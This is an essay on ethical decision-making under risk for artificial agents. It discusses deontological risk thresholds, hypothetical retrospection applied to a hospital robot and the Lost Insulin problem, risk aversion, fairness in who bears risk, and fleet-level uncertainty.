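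If we counted only the risks that each agent has taken, juries could face different standards of proof for the same crime. A jury whose members had never convicted anybody might need to be 95% sure of guilt, while a jury that had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of being innocent might need to be 99% sure.

Another reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, applies the threshold to each potential victim. The rescuer may shoot both skiers because neither has more than an 8% chance of being wrongfully killed. This solves the original case, but the problem returns when two acts endanger the same person.

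It also makes spreading a risk too attractive. In Huemer's example, the limit is 10% per person and a soldier can end a war in any of three ways:

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1% | Forbidden |
| Bomb 500 people, with a 10% chance that all are non-combatants | 10% | Permissible |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million non-combatants | 10% | Permissible |

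The rule ranks the certain deaths of a million innocent people as better than a 10.1% chance of killing one. This objection is stronger than the one about the skiers because it concerns which act is worse, not just how to count acts.

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney applies the threshold to each choice. A rescuer who could shoot either skier alone makes two choices, even if one bullet would kill both. Shooting both skiers is therefore permissible, however many bullets it takes. But if the rescuer can only shoot both or neither, the rescuer makes a single choice with a 15% risk, which the theory forbids. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive but argues that anyone who believes in absolute prohibitions must accept something at least as odd.

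The argument starts with an agent who takes a 1% risk of killing one innocent person to save ten others, which seems permissible. If the agent does this 1,000 times with different people, the probability of killing at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. On average, the agent kills ten innocent people and saves 10,000. Suppose instead that the agent can take all 1,000 risks at once by pressing a button, and the risks are linked so that exactly ten of the targets are innocent. Pressing the button kills ten innocent people for certain, which an absolute prohibition forbids. A defender of the prohibition has to find a morally important difference somewhere between the first act and pressing the button. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place to find it is between making 1,000 choices and making one.

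Another reply is that the prohibition covers only intended harm, since people may be sure of their own intentions even when they cannot be sure of the results. Huemer answers that an agent can intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent. The rescuer certainly intends to shoot the skier but may not know whether the skier is innocent, so the question of how much risk is acceptable remains.

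### Why one threshold and not another

Tarsney also tries to show that a threshold need not be arbitrary. Suppose a man has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that day. The possible outcomes, from best to worst, are keeping a promise, enjoying the game without having promised, helping without having promised, and breaking a promise.

If p is the probability that he made the promise, helping has probability p of a result at least as good as enjoying the game innocently, and going to the game has probability 1 − p. Helping is also certain to avoid the worst result. Helping therefore stochastically dominates going to the game only when p is at least 0.5, because it is then at least as likely to reach every level of result and more likely to reach some. This threshold depends on the order of the results and requires no numbers for how bad they are.

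But a threshold of 0.5 is far too high for serious wrongs. A judge should not punish a defendant who has a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney treats stochastic dominance as a minimum requirement and allows stricter rules. Those rules would need their own justification, and basing them on how serious the violation is would bring the theory closer to expected cost.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, describes a related strategy of ignoring sufficiently improbable possibilities. A one-in-a-billion chance of breaking a promise would then not forbid an action. The agent still needs a probability cut-off, and many risks below the cut-off can add up to a risk above it.

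### Giving the prohibition a finite weight

Huemer prefers to drop the absolute prohibition. If a violation that is certain to occur has a weight of W, a violation with probability p has a weight of p × W. Suppose that killing an innocent skier is as bad as letting 50 people die, and that each shot has an 8% chance of killing an innocent skier. Each shot then has an expected cost equivalent to letting 4 people die, and it saves 10. Both shots together have an expected cost of 8 and save 20, so the rescuer may fire both. This is the expected-cost rule with a high cost for killing. It also permits killing a person who is certainly innocent if doing so saves more than 50 others.

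A theory can avoid that consequence by limiting the value of the benefits. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives has a value of at most 100, however many people are saved, and killing an innocent person has a value of -1,000. Saving lives can then never justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough lives can justify a risk of up to 10%.

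The skier case is still awkward for this theory. Suppose that saving n lives is worth 100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), and that p is 6%. Saving one group is worth 65 and the shot has an expected cost of 60, so either shot alone is permissible. Saving both groups is worth only 88, but the two shots together have an expected cost of 120, so firing both is not. The second shot stops being permissible once the rescuer has fired the first, so the theory doesn't contradict itself. But the second group then dies because the rescuer has already saved the first, which would be hard to justify to the second group.

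Another reason some philosophers reject expected utility is that, in the standard theory, the value of an outcome does not depend on how likely it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who recklessly endangers another person and, by luck, does no harm. A critic might say that this is morally worse than a safe act with the same result. Judging the act properly requires considering both its outcome and what the agent knew beforehand.

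### Hypothetical retrospection

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a procedure he calls *hypothetical retrospection*. The agent imagines each way an action might turn out, looks back from the end of it, and asks whether the decision would be defensible given what was known when it was made.

Kolker and colleagues (2023) give the example of a choice between taking an apple and tossing a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. An agent who tosses the coin and wins has nothing to defend. If the agent loses, they can still say that an even chance of a holiday was better than an apple. An agent who takes the apple has no such defence for giving up that chance, so the agent should toss the coin.

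Hansson avoids the word "regret" because people often regret things they could not have known about. The procedure is meant to find a flaw in the decision itself, which Kolker and colleagues call *negative retrospection*. It always compares an action with the alternatives and concentrates on outcomes that are both probable and hard to defend. It can also include intentions, rights and broken rules. If every action has some outcome the agent could not defend, the agent should choose the action most likely to be defensible.

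Hansson did not give exact steps for comparing outcomes. Kolker and colleagues supplied them, first for single actions and then, in 2025, for policies in a Markov decision process.

### Arguments, attacks and non-acceptability

The 2025 method starts by listing the *histories* of each policy, which are the complete sequences of states and actions that the policy might produce. For every policy π and history h, it creates an argument that it was right to use π, even though h was the result. One argument can *attack* another that supports a different policy. The argument for π from history h attacks the argument for π′ from history h′ if the answer to both of these *critical questions* is yes:

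1. Did h′ violate the moral theory when h did not?
2. Was π′ expected to violate the theory more than π was?

For a theory that minimizes cost, the first question is whether h had a lower cost than h′, and the second is whether π had a lower expected cost than π′. Under the second question, an agent is not faulted for bad luck alone, because a bad result counts against a policy only if an alternative looked better beforehand.

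The *non-acceptability* of a policy is:

N(π) = Σ P(h) × (number of attacks on the argument from h)

The sum covers all the histories of π, and the agent picks the policy with the lowest total. Several moral theories can produce attacks at once. A designer can also rank the theories, so that an attack from a lower-ranked theory does not count if the attacked policy is better under a higher-ranked one.

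Kolker and colleagues count attacks inconsistently. The formula counts every attack, but a worked figure in the published paper counts each attacked argument only once, as does the 2023 version.

### PASS and WAIT by hand

Suppose the hospital robot can only pass the patient or wait, and that it uses two theories of equal rank. One minimizes cost, and the other forbids the robot to injure a patient. There are three arguments:

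| Argument | Probability | Attacks based on cost | Attacks based on the ban | Contribution to N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASS, no injury (cost 0) | 0.99 | None | None | 0 |
| PASS, injury (cost 100) | 0.01 | None | 1, from WAIT | 0.01 |
| WAIT (cost 1.8) | 1 | 1, from PASS with no injury | None | 1 |

Passing has the lower expected cost, so only its arguments can attack on grounds of cost. The argument from the safe pass attacks WAIT because its cost of 0 is less than WAIT's 1.8. WAIT attacks the argument from the pass that causes an injury, because waiting avoided a violation and had the lower probability of one. PASS has a non-acceptability of 0.01 and WAIT has 1, so the robot passes, as it would under expected cost.

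If the ban ranks above cost, the attack on WAIT no longer counts. WAIT then has a non-acceptability of 0, and the robot waits.

An absolute ban in the 2025 paper treats any probability above zero as a violation. If waiting carried even a one in a billion risk of injury, both actions would violate the ban, so neither would look worse under the second question. The ban would then produce no attacks, and the robot would pass even if the ban ranked first. The 2023 version avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities of a violation.

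### When the method agrees with expected cost

If minimizing expected cost is the only theory, the method always selects the same policies as the expected-cost rule. Nothing can attack the policy with the lowest expected cost, because the second question requires an alternative with a lower expected cost. Its non-acceptability is therefore 0. Any policy with a higher expected cost has at least one outcome worse than the best outcome of the policy with the lowest expected cost, so its non-acceptability is above 0.

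A library example in the 2023 paper follows this pattern. An automated library can recommend a useful book to a student before a test, but only by using data about what other students borrowed. The student has a 54% chance of passing with the recommendation and a 30% chance without it, so the method recommends the book if only passing counts. Recommending it also carries a 5% chance that the other students find out. When Kolker and colleagues made this five times as bad as passing was good, the expected value of recommending the book fell to 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below 0.30, and the method stopped recommending it.

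The two rules can disagree when there is more than one theory. Kolker and colleagues returned to counting only the test result and added a ban on misusing data. Every outcome of recommending the book breaks the ban, so recommending it has a non-acceptability of 1, counting each attacked argument once. Ignoring the book is open to attack only if the student fails, so its non-acceptability is the probability of failure, 0.7. The library therefore ignores the book, even though this lowers the student's chance of passing by 24 percentage points.

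Expected cost and non-acceptability also rank the actions differently in the original two-hour Lost Insulin problem. Stealing the insulin has an expected cost of 5, against 8.4 for waiting throughout. With an equally ranked ban on stealing, waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84 in the published figure, which is the probability that Hal dies. Stealing has 1.0 because every outcome includes a theft, so Hal should wait. Counting every attack raises the non-acceptability of stealing to 3 and leaves waiting at 0.84.

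More worryingly, the method can ignore how bad an outcome is. In the corridor example, suppose that waiting usually has no cost, but has a 0.005 probability of delaying the medicine so long that a patient suffers harm with a cost of 400. Waiting then has an expected cost of 2.0, twice that of passing. With the ban and cost ranked equally, PASS has a non-acceptability of 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 and WAIT has 0.005 × 2 = 0.01, so the robot waits. If the harm had a cost of 40,000, waiting would have an expected cost of 200, but its non-acceptability would still be 0.01, because the size of a cost affects which arguments can attack but not how much each attack counts.

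### The enlarged Lost Insulin problem

Kolker and colleagues tested the 2025 method on their expanded version of Lost Insulin, which has 286 combinations of state and time. Hal has a 0.2 chance of being arrested on the way to Carla's house, which would force him to wait. Once there, he must search for the insulin. He can leave a large sum of money, which has a 0.7 chance of covering the insulin's cost, or a small sum, which has a 0.1 chance. Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying in each ten-minute step without her insulin.

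The researchers treated Hal's life and Carla's life as separate theories and then added rules about stealing:

| Theories and ranks | Non-acceptability | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both lives equal | 0.109 | Steal |
| Carla's life first | 0 | Wait |
| Hal's life first | 0 | Steal |
| Both lives and a ban on stealing, all equal | 0.237 | Steal |
| Hal's life and a rule allowing theft with compensation, equal; Carla's life lower | 0.147 | Steal and leave the large sum |

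In all three cases where the non-acceptability was above zero, the method chose stealing. The 0.109 appears to come from the risk to Carla, although Kolker and colleagues suggest that it arises because Hal might steal the insulin and die anyway. When Hal's life ranks first, the same policy has a non-acceptability of 0, so no alternative was better for Hal. The attacks must therefore come from the theory about Carla's life. If her death still has a cost of 10, her expected cost of 1.10 implies an 11% chance that she dies, which is close to 0.109.

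The ban on stealing adds 0.128. This matches the probability that Hal survives the journey, avoids arrest and survives the search (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.4). If that is the explanation, the ban has little effect because Hal usually dies or gets caught before he can steal anything. In the two-hour version, where the theft always succeeds, the same ban is enough to make him wait. It seems wrong that a plan to steal should become more acceptable because it is likely to fail.

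The results don't show that paying Carla made the theft more acceptable. Although 0.147 is lower than 0.237, the compensation test also ranked Carla's life below Hal's, and this change alone reduces the figure from 0.109 to 0. The compensation rule then adds 0.147, which is more than the outright ban added when both lives were equal.

The experiment also does little to distinguish the method from minimizing expected cost. The expected costs to Hal and Carla sum to about 10.03 for the stealing policy and 10.21 for waiting, so an agent that minimized the sum would also prefer stealing.

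Kolker and colleagues expect the method's time and memory use to grow exponentially, because the number of histories can. Comparing two policies with a million histories each could take a trillion checks, although the program saves work by merging histories with the same moral results. They suggest looking only a few steps ahead or sampling the histories. Sampling would make rare harms easy to miss, as it does in ordinary simulation.

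### Expected utility inside the second question

Kolker and colleagues present the method as an alternative to maximizing expected utility, but its utilitarian version uses expected utility to answer the second critical question. When utilitarianism is the only theory used, the arguments and attacks have no effect on the choice. The method is then equally open to doubts about the probabilities, or about whether a 1% risk of a cost of 100 is as bad as a certain cost of 1.

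Replacing expected cost with another measure would change the verdict but not the method's structure. If the second question used the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes (CVaR), the robot would wait. With a single theory, the method picks the action that ranks first on the second question.

Hypothetical retrospection adds a way to combine theories that have no common scale, such as a count of lives and a ban on theft. It also lets a robot explain its decisions. If the robot injures a patient, it can report that waiting would have avoided the injury but had a higher expected cost. The patient can then dispute the costs or the probabilities. An expected-cost calculation could supply the same explanation, but hypothetical retrospection makes the explanation part of the decision.

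The objection applies less directly to Hansson, who did not say that expected utility must determine whether a decision is defensible. His procedure still needs some account of when a chance was good enough to justify a bad result. The answer is obvious in the coin toss, but would not be if the chance of winning the holiday were one in a million. Kolker and colleagues discuss a similar case and conclude that expected utility "clearly has a part to play".

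## Whether a moral agent should be averse to risk

In the corridor example, PASS has the lower expected cost, but WAIT has the lower average cost over the worst 5% of outcomes (CVaR). Which measure to use depends on how much weight a moral agent may give to the worse possibilities, especially when somebody else will suffer them.

### Arguments for ranking by expected cost

The best-known argument is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which also gives the cost scale its meaning. It assumes four axioms about an agent's preferences between gambles. The agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences never run in a circle. If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Under the fourth axiom, called the *independence axiom*, if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and C is better than a gamble between B and C with the same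 probabilities. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility.

The argument for independence is that if C happens, the choice between A and B makes no difference, and if C doesn't happen, A is better. CVaR violates this axiom. It ranks WAIT above PASS in the corridor, but PASS above WAIT before the hospital trip, when there is also a 95% chance of meeting nobody.

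Many people violate the axiom too. In an example from Maurice Allais, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1m) to be greater than 0.1 × u($5m), and the second requires the reverse. Defenders of expected utility conclude that one of the two preferences is a mistake, while critics conclude that the axiom is wrong.

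John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem extends the argument to groups. As Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, explains, it has three premises:

- Expected utility measures each person's interests under risk.
- The overall ranking also follows expected utility.
- The overall ranking respects the *Pareto principle*, so a prospect that is better for everyone is better overall.

Overall utility must therefore be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The agent adds up each person's expected ethical cost, perhaps with weights, and cannot apply extra caution to the total. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small violations of the Pareto principle still lead to a ranking close to a weighted sum, so a critic of the theorem has to reject a premise outright.

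A more practical argument is that expected cost works well in the long run. Over 10,000 independent passes at a known 1% risk, the average cost has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it will almost certainly be between 0.7 and 1.3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections, including that many choices happen only once and that repeated ones may not be independent. For example, a patient who is still ill after one course of antibiotics is more likely to be ill after the next, because resistant bacteria may have spread. *On expected utility, part 1* illustrates the problem with one-off choices with a case in which an agent can either save one person for certain or take a gamble that has a higher expected value but will probably save nobody, with no later gambles to make up for the loss.

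### Risk aversion and a higher cost for severe harm

Raising the cost of an injury from 100 to 200 would make the robot take the detour. The robot would still be neutral about risk, because the only change would be in how bad the designer considers an injury.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting at least one. Only the latter is averse to risk in the sense that conflicts with expected utility.

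Choices without risk can distinguish a designer who assigns injury a high cost from one who is averse to risk. Suppose a hospital must accept either a certain injury or a certain delay, and the delay has a cost of 150. A designer who sets the cost of an injury at 200 will choose the delay. A risk-averse designer who sets it at 100 will choose the injury, because aversion to risk makes no difference when both results are certain. Anyone who thinks the second choice is wrong should raise the cost of an injury before adopting a new rule for risk.

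In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma describes a rescue centre that can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. If every life counts equally, the gamble has the higher expected value, at 1.5 lives saved. Thoma believes that many people would still save the one, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral. Changing the costs assigned to the outcomes cannot easily explain this choice. Expected value favours the gamble even when the chance of saving three is only 34%.

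Some theorists would fit this choice into expected utility anyway, by defining utility as whatever numbers reproduce a person's preferences. The forum post *Ethical Choice under Uncertainty* likewise treats risk aversion as a curve in the function that values outcomes. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if a person who maximizes expected utility would reject an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth, that person must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum. A function curved enough to explain mild caution about small stakes therefore implies absurd caution about large ones.

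Another way to save expected utility theory is to count regret as part of an outcome, so that getting nothing is worse for someone who gave up a certain million. This can explain Allais's choices, but if theorists can redescribe outcomes freely, any pattern of choices is consistent with the theory.

### Taking risks for other people

Lara Buchak rejects the independence axiom. On Buchak's view, utilities measure how good the outcomes are and probabilities measure how likely they are, but neither determines how much weight to give to worse outcomes compared with better ones. Reasonable people can therefore choose differently even if they agree on all the utilities and probabilities.

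*Taking risks on behalf of another* distinguishes three views about which attitude to risk an agent should use when choosing for someone else: the agent may use any rational attitude, must use a particular one, or must defer to the person affected. Buchak (2017) combines the last two in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, arguing that we should generally choose as the person would if we know which risks they are willing to take, and otherwise use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

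Buchak imagines an acquaintance whose sore shoulder is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat greatly relieves a spasm but makes a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice does nothing for a spasm and slightly relieves a pulled muscle. Either choice seems reasonable for oneself, but Buchak thinks we should give the acquaintance ice, since we cannot subject people to risks they might not accept. Finding out that most people would risk the heat does not justify applying it if a sizeable minority would refuse. By contrast, when we don't know whether someone prefers chocolate or vanilla ice cream, neither flavor is the default, and learning that most people prefer chocolate gives us a good reason to buy it.

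The rule has limits. Buchak would apply heat if a pulled muscle were very unlikely, and considers it unreasonable to stay at home forever to avoid car accidents. These examples count against the worst-case rule but don't establish whether a 5% tail is too cautious. The corridor case is also harder than the shoulder case because the two kinds of harm affect different people. One patient might fall while another waits for the medicine, so caution on behalf of the first makes the second wait longer.

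Buchak uses the *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose a society without knowing their place in it, to handle conflicts between people. Harsanyi assumed that they would consider themselves equally likely to be anyone and maximize expected utility, which leads to utilitarianism. John Rawls denied that they could assign probabilities and argued that they would choose the society whose worst-off members fare best. Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but uses risk-weighted expected utility, which gives extra weight to people who are relatively badly off without ignoring everyone else.

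Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, replies that this method can recommend choices that every rational individual affected would reject, and choices certain to produce a worse distribution. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, disputes the thought experiment's assumptions, including equal chances. Nebel's objection is more damaging for a designer, because the method was meant to justify a risky choice to the people it affects.

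Irreversible harm supports higher costs and longer horizons more clearly than it supports risk aversion. A hospital cannot undo a death, and an agent that causes a disaster may have no later decisions over which its losses could average out. Expected cost can include much of this, because the Bellman equations count everything that follows from an action, including the options it removes. Fleurbaey makes a similar point about catastrophes that affect a whole population. The wish to avoid them above all else may come from worry about future generations, and an evaluation that already includes those generations does not need an extra penalty. Irreversibility also supports extra caution about the model, since nobody can undo the harm if the model turns out to be wrong.

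### How people judge risky choices

People are somewhat more cautious when choosing for others than for themselves. Pavel Atanasov combined 28 results from 18 studies with 4,784 participants, according to Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021). Choices for others were more risk-averse by 0.15 standard deviations, a small difference. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations where losses were possible and was not significant where participants could only gain. This fits Buchak's rule, since the harms in ethical decisions are losses, but the effect is too small to show that most people follow the rule.

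Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, ran two studies with 1,638 participants in total. They asked participants what a self-driving car should do when it might hit someone, with the probabilities sometimes known and sometimes unknown. They also asked how participants judged the car after it had harmed a road user. Participants tended to treat staying in the lane and braking as an acceptable default, even when this did not minimize expected harm.

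In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths, 0.002 instead of 0.003. Thoma suggests that many people would stay in the lane to rule out killing two. But staying in the lane is also the default, so they might choose it because they prefer defaults, not because they are averse to risk. The rescue example is better evidence of risk aversion, though Thoma does not report a survey for either example.

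### Who bears the risk

Expected cost adds up harms without regard to who faces them. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients and four options, each with an expected number of one patient harmed:

| Option | Highest risk to any one patient | Chance that anyone is harmed | Average number harmed in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm one known patient | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Harm one patient, chosen by lottery | 1% | 100% | 1 |
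| Give each patient a separate 1% risk | 1% | 63% | 3.4 |
| Take a 1% risk of harming all 100 | 1% | 1% | 20 |

If each harm has the same cost and the costs add up, all four options have the same expected cost, but most people would object most strongly to the first. CVaR doesn't capture this objection, because it ranks the first option equal to the lottery and better than the two that spread the risk independently or share it. A designer can't get fairness by changing the risk measure, because aversion to a high total is a different concern from fairness to individuals.

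*Ex ante* views rank actions by each person's prospects beforehand. On these views, any of the last three options is better than the first, because none of them exposes anyone to more than a 1% risk. *Ex post* views rank actions by their final results. On these views, the first two options are equally good, because each ends with one patient harmed and 99 unharmed.

The two views drop different premises of Harsanyi's argument. According to Fleurbaey, people who want equal prospects (the ex ante view) keep the Pareto principle but drop the premise that the overall ranking follows expected utility. This can lead them to approve a change that is certain to turn out badly. In Fleurbaey's example, climate change will either help the extreme latitudes and harm the low ones or do the reverse. Nobody's prospects are worse beforehand, so people who hold the ex ante view judge the change harmless,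 even though both possible results are far worse by that view's own standard.

People who want equal results keep expected utility for the overall ranking but drop the Pareto principle. Suppose Ann and Bob can each have a utility of 1.9 for certain, or toss one coin that gives both of them 4 or both of them 0. Each prefers the coin, which has an expected utility of 2. A common ex post method adds the square roots of their utilities to give more weight to low ones. The certain option then scores 2.76 and the coin scores 2, so the method ranks the certain option higher even though both people prefer the coin and neither option creates any inequality.

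Fleurbaey proposes converting each final result into the equal level of utility that would be just as good, then taking the expected value. With the same square roots, the coin has an expected value of 2, which is higher than the certain 1.9. If the coin instead gives one of them 4 and the other 0, the equivalent equal level is ((√4 + √0)/2)² = 1, so the certain option is better. This avoids both problems, but it makes it harder to evaluate a decision for one group separately. In principle, the agent might have to consider how well off the dead were when they were alive.

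Contractualists, who ask whether an action can be justified to each person, have a similar dispute. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues against the view that an agent should satisfy the strongest individual claim, measured by each person's expected value beforehand. In a case from *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, releasing a hazard over Florida would cost one known man a leg, while releasing it over California would give each of 40 million people a small risk of death. If exactly one Californian would die, each has a risk of 1 in 40 million. The man in Florida has the strongest claim beforehand, so the ex ante view favours releasing the hazard over California, even though someone there is certain to die. Expected cost and the ex post view favour releasing it over Florida.

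The same article proposes using objective risk instead of risk estimated from the evidence. Suppose one of the 100 patients has a hidden allergy to a cleaning product. The staff would put each patient's risk at 1%, but the allergic patient's objective risk is 100%, so that patient has as strong a complaint as a known victim. Before a fair lottery is drawn, however, every patient's objective risk is 1%. This explains why a fair lottery seems better than exploiting ignorance about who will be harmed, but it requires the agent to know which kind of chance it faces.

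A designer can also include fairness in the ethical cost, since that cost may depend on the action as well as the result. Harming a patient without a fair lottery could have an ethical cost of 120 instead of 100. The lottery would then have the lower expected cost. The formula therefore accounts for who bears the risk only if the designer includes that concern in the costs.

### The moral proxy problem

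A robot's designer must also decide whom the robot acts for, which Thoma calls the *moral proxy problem*. An artificial agent that is not itself morally responsible acts on behalf of some person or group, but it is often unclear which. It could stand in for a *low-level agent*, such as the car's owner or the hospital porter it replaces, who would have faced each decision separately, or for a *high-level agent*, such as a designer or regulator, who settles thousands of decisions at once.

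How much risk aversion is reasonable depends on whether decisions are judged one at a time or together. If 100 rescue centres each save one person for certain, they save 100 people in total. If they all take the 50% chance of saving three, they save 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. In the lane example, staying in the lane in 100,000 decisions would kill 300 people on average. Changing lanes would kill 200 on average, with only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. Thoma concludes that caution which is reasonable in one decision is unreasonable as a policy for many, if the decisions are independent.

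There are reasons to take either the owner's perspective or the designer's. People reasonably disagree about risk, which supports letting owners choose a setting for their own machines. Owners also live with the memory of any harm, and it seems unfair to hold them responsible for a choice that makes sense only across a whole fleet. But the designer does decide for the whole fleet, and in Thoma's examples a cautious setting would almost certainly cause more deaths. Sharing responsibility between owner and designer does not solve the problem, because the software still needs one setting.

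*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) similarly distinguishes a *proxy*, an AI system that copies its user's attitude to risk, from an *off-the-shelf tool*, whose attitude the developer sets or restricts to get good results. The paper compares this to the difference between a personal assistant, who mostly follows a client's instructions, and a lawyer, who is limited by professional standards in what they may do for a client. A hospital robot is more like the tool, since the person it might injure is usually not its user.

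### One robot or a fleet

The corridor example shows how the number of decisions changes a cautious ranking. The table gives the CVaR of the worst 5% for the total cost, if the injury probability is known to be 0.01 and each decision is independent:

| Number of decisions | PASS | DETOUR | WAIT | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 1.8 | WAIT |
| 100 | 345 | 160 | 180 | DETOUR |
| 1,000 | 1,700 | 1,533 | 1,800 | DETOUR |
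| 10,000 | 12,100 | 15,100 | 18,000 | PASS |

For 10,000 passes, the number of injuries has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 9.95. The worst 5% of a normal distribution averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, which gives 120.5 injuries and a cost of about 12,050. The exact distribution is slightly skewed towards high numbers, which raises the cost to about 12,100. PASS ranks above WAIT after roughly 800 decisions and above DETOUR after roughly 1,700, beyond which a risk-averse designer and a risk-neutral one choose the same action.

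This agreement does not answer the objections about fairness. The designer who chooses PASS can be almost certain that around 100 patients will be injured, though each faced only a 1% risk. Someone who judges the policy ex ante can justify it to each patient beforehand, but someone who judges it ex post has to compare 100 injuries with thousands of slightly late deliveries, and may deny that small delays can add up to something worse than an injury.

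The agreement also depends on knowing the injury probability. If the engineers have only a uniform prior and the three injuries in 300 trials, the average probability is 0.0132. Every robot in the fleet has the same unknown true probability. Across the fleet's 10,000 decisions, the worst 5% of cases now have an average cost of about 3.0 per pass, or about 30,000 in total. PASS again ranks last, and DETOUR ranks first.

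The reason is that the uncertainty about the average cost has two parts. For n passes:

Variance of the average cost = variance of the true expected cost + (average variance of one outcome)/n

With these data, the sum is 0.43 + 130/n. The second term comes from luck in individual passes, and it falls from 130 for one pass to 0.013 for 10,000. The first term comes from the engineers' uncertainty about the probability, and it stays at 0.43 however many robots they build. If the true probability is 0.03, more passes only bring the average cost closer to 3.0.

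If the errors were separate, with each pass's unknown probability drawn independently from the same distribution, the CVaR would be about 1.57 per pass for 10,000 passes and 1.40 for 100,000. PASS would rank second in the smaller fleet and first in the larger one. Human porters are closer to this case because some overestimate the risk and others underestimate it. Replacing them with identical software turns many separate errors into one shared error. Thoma argues for risk neutrality on the assumption that the decisions are independent, and a fleet running the same model may violate that assumption even if the patients have no connection to each other.

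A risk-neutral designer would still choose PASS, at an expected cost of 1.32, because shared error changes the spread of possible results but not their average. The size of the fleet gives a risk-averse designer reason for confidence only once the engineers have estimated the injury probability well. The figure of 30,000 also holds only if nobody changes the policy along the way. If the true probability is 0.03, the first 1,000 passes would injure about 30 patients instead of the expected 13, and a hospital that kept good records could stop long before the fleet reached 10,000.
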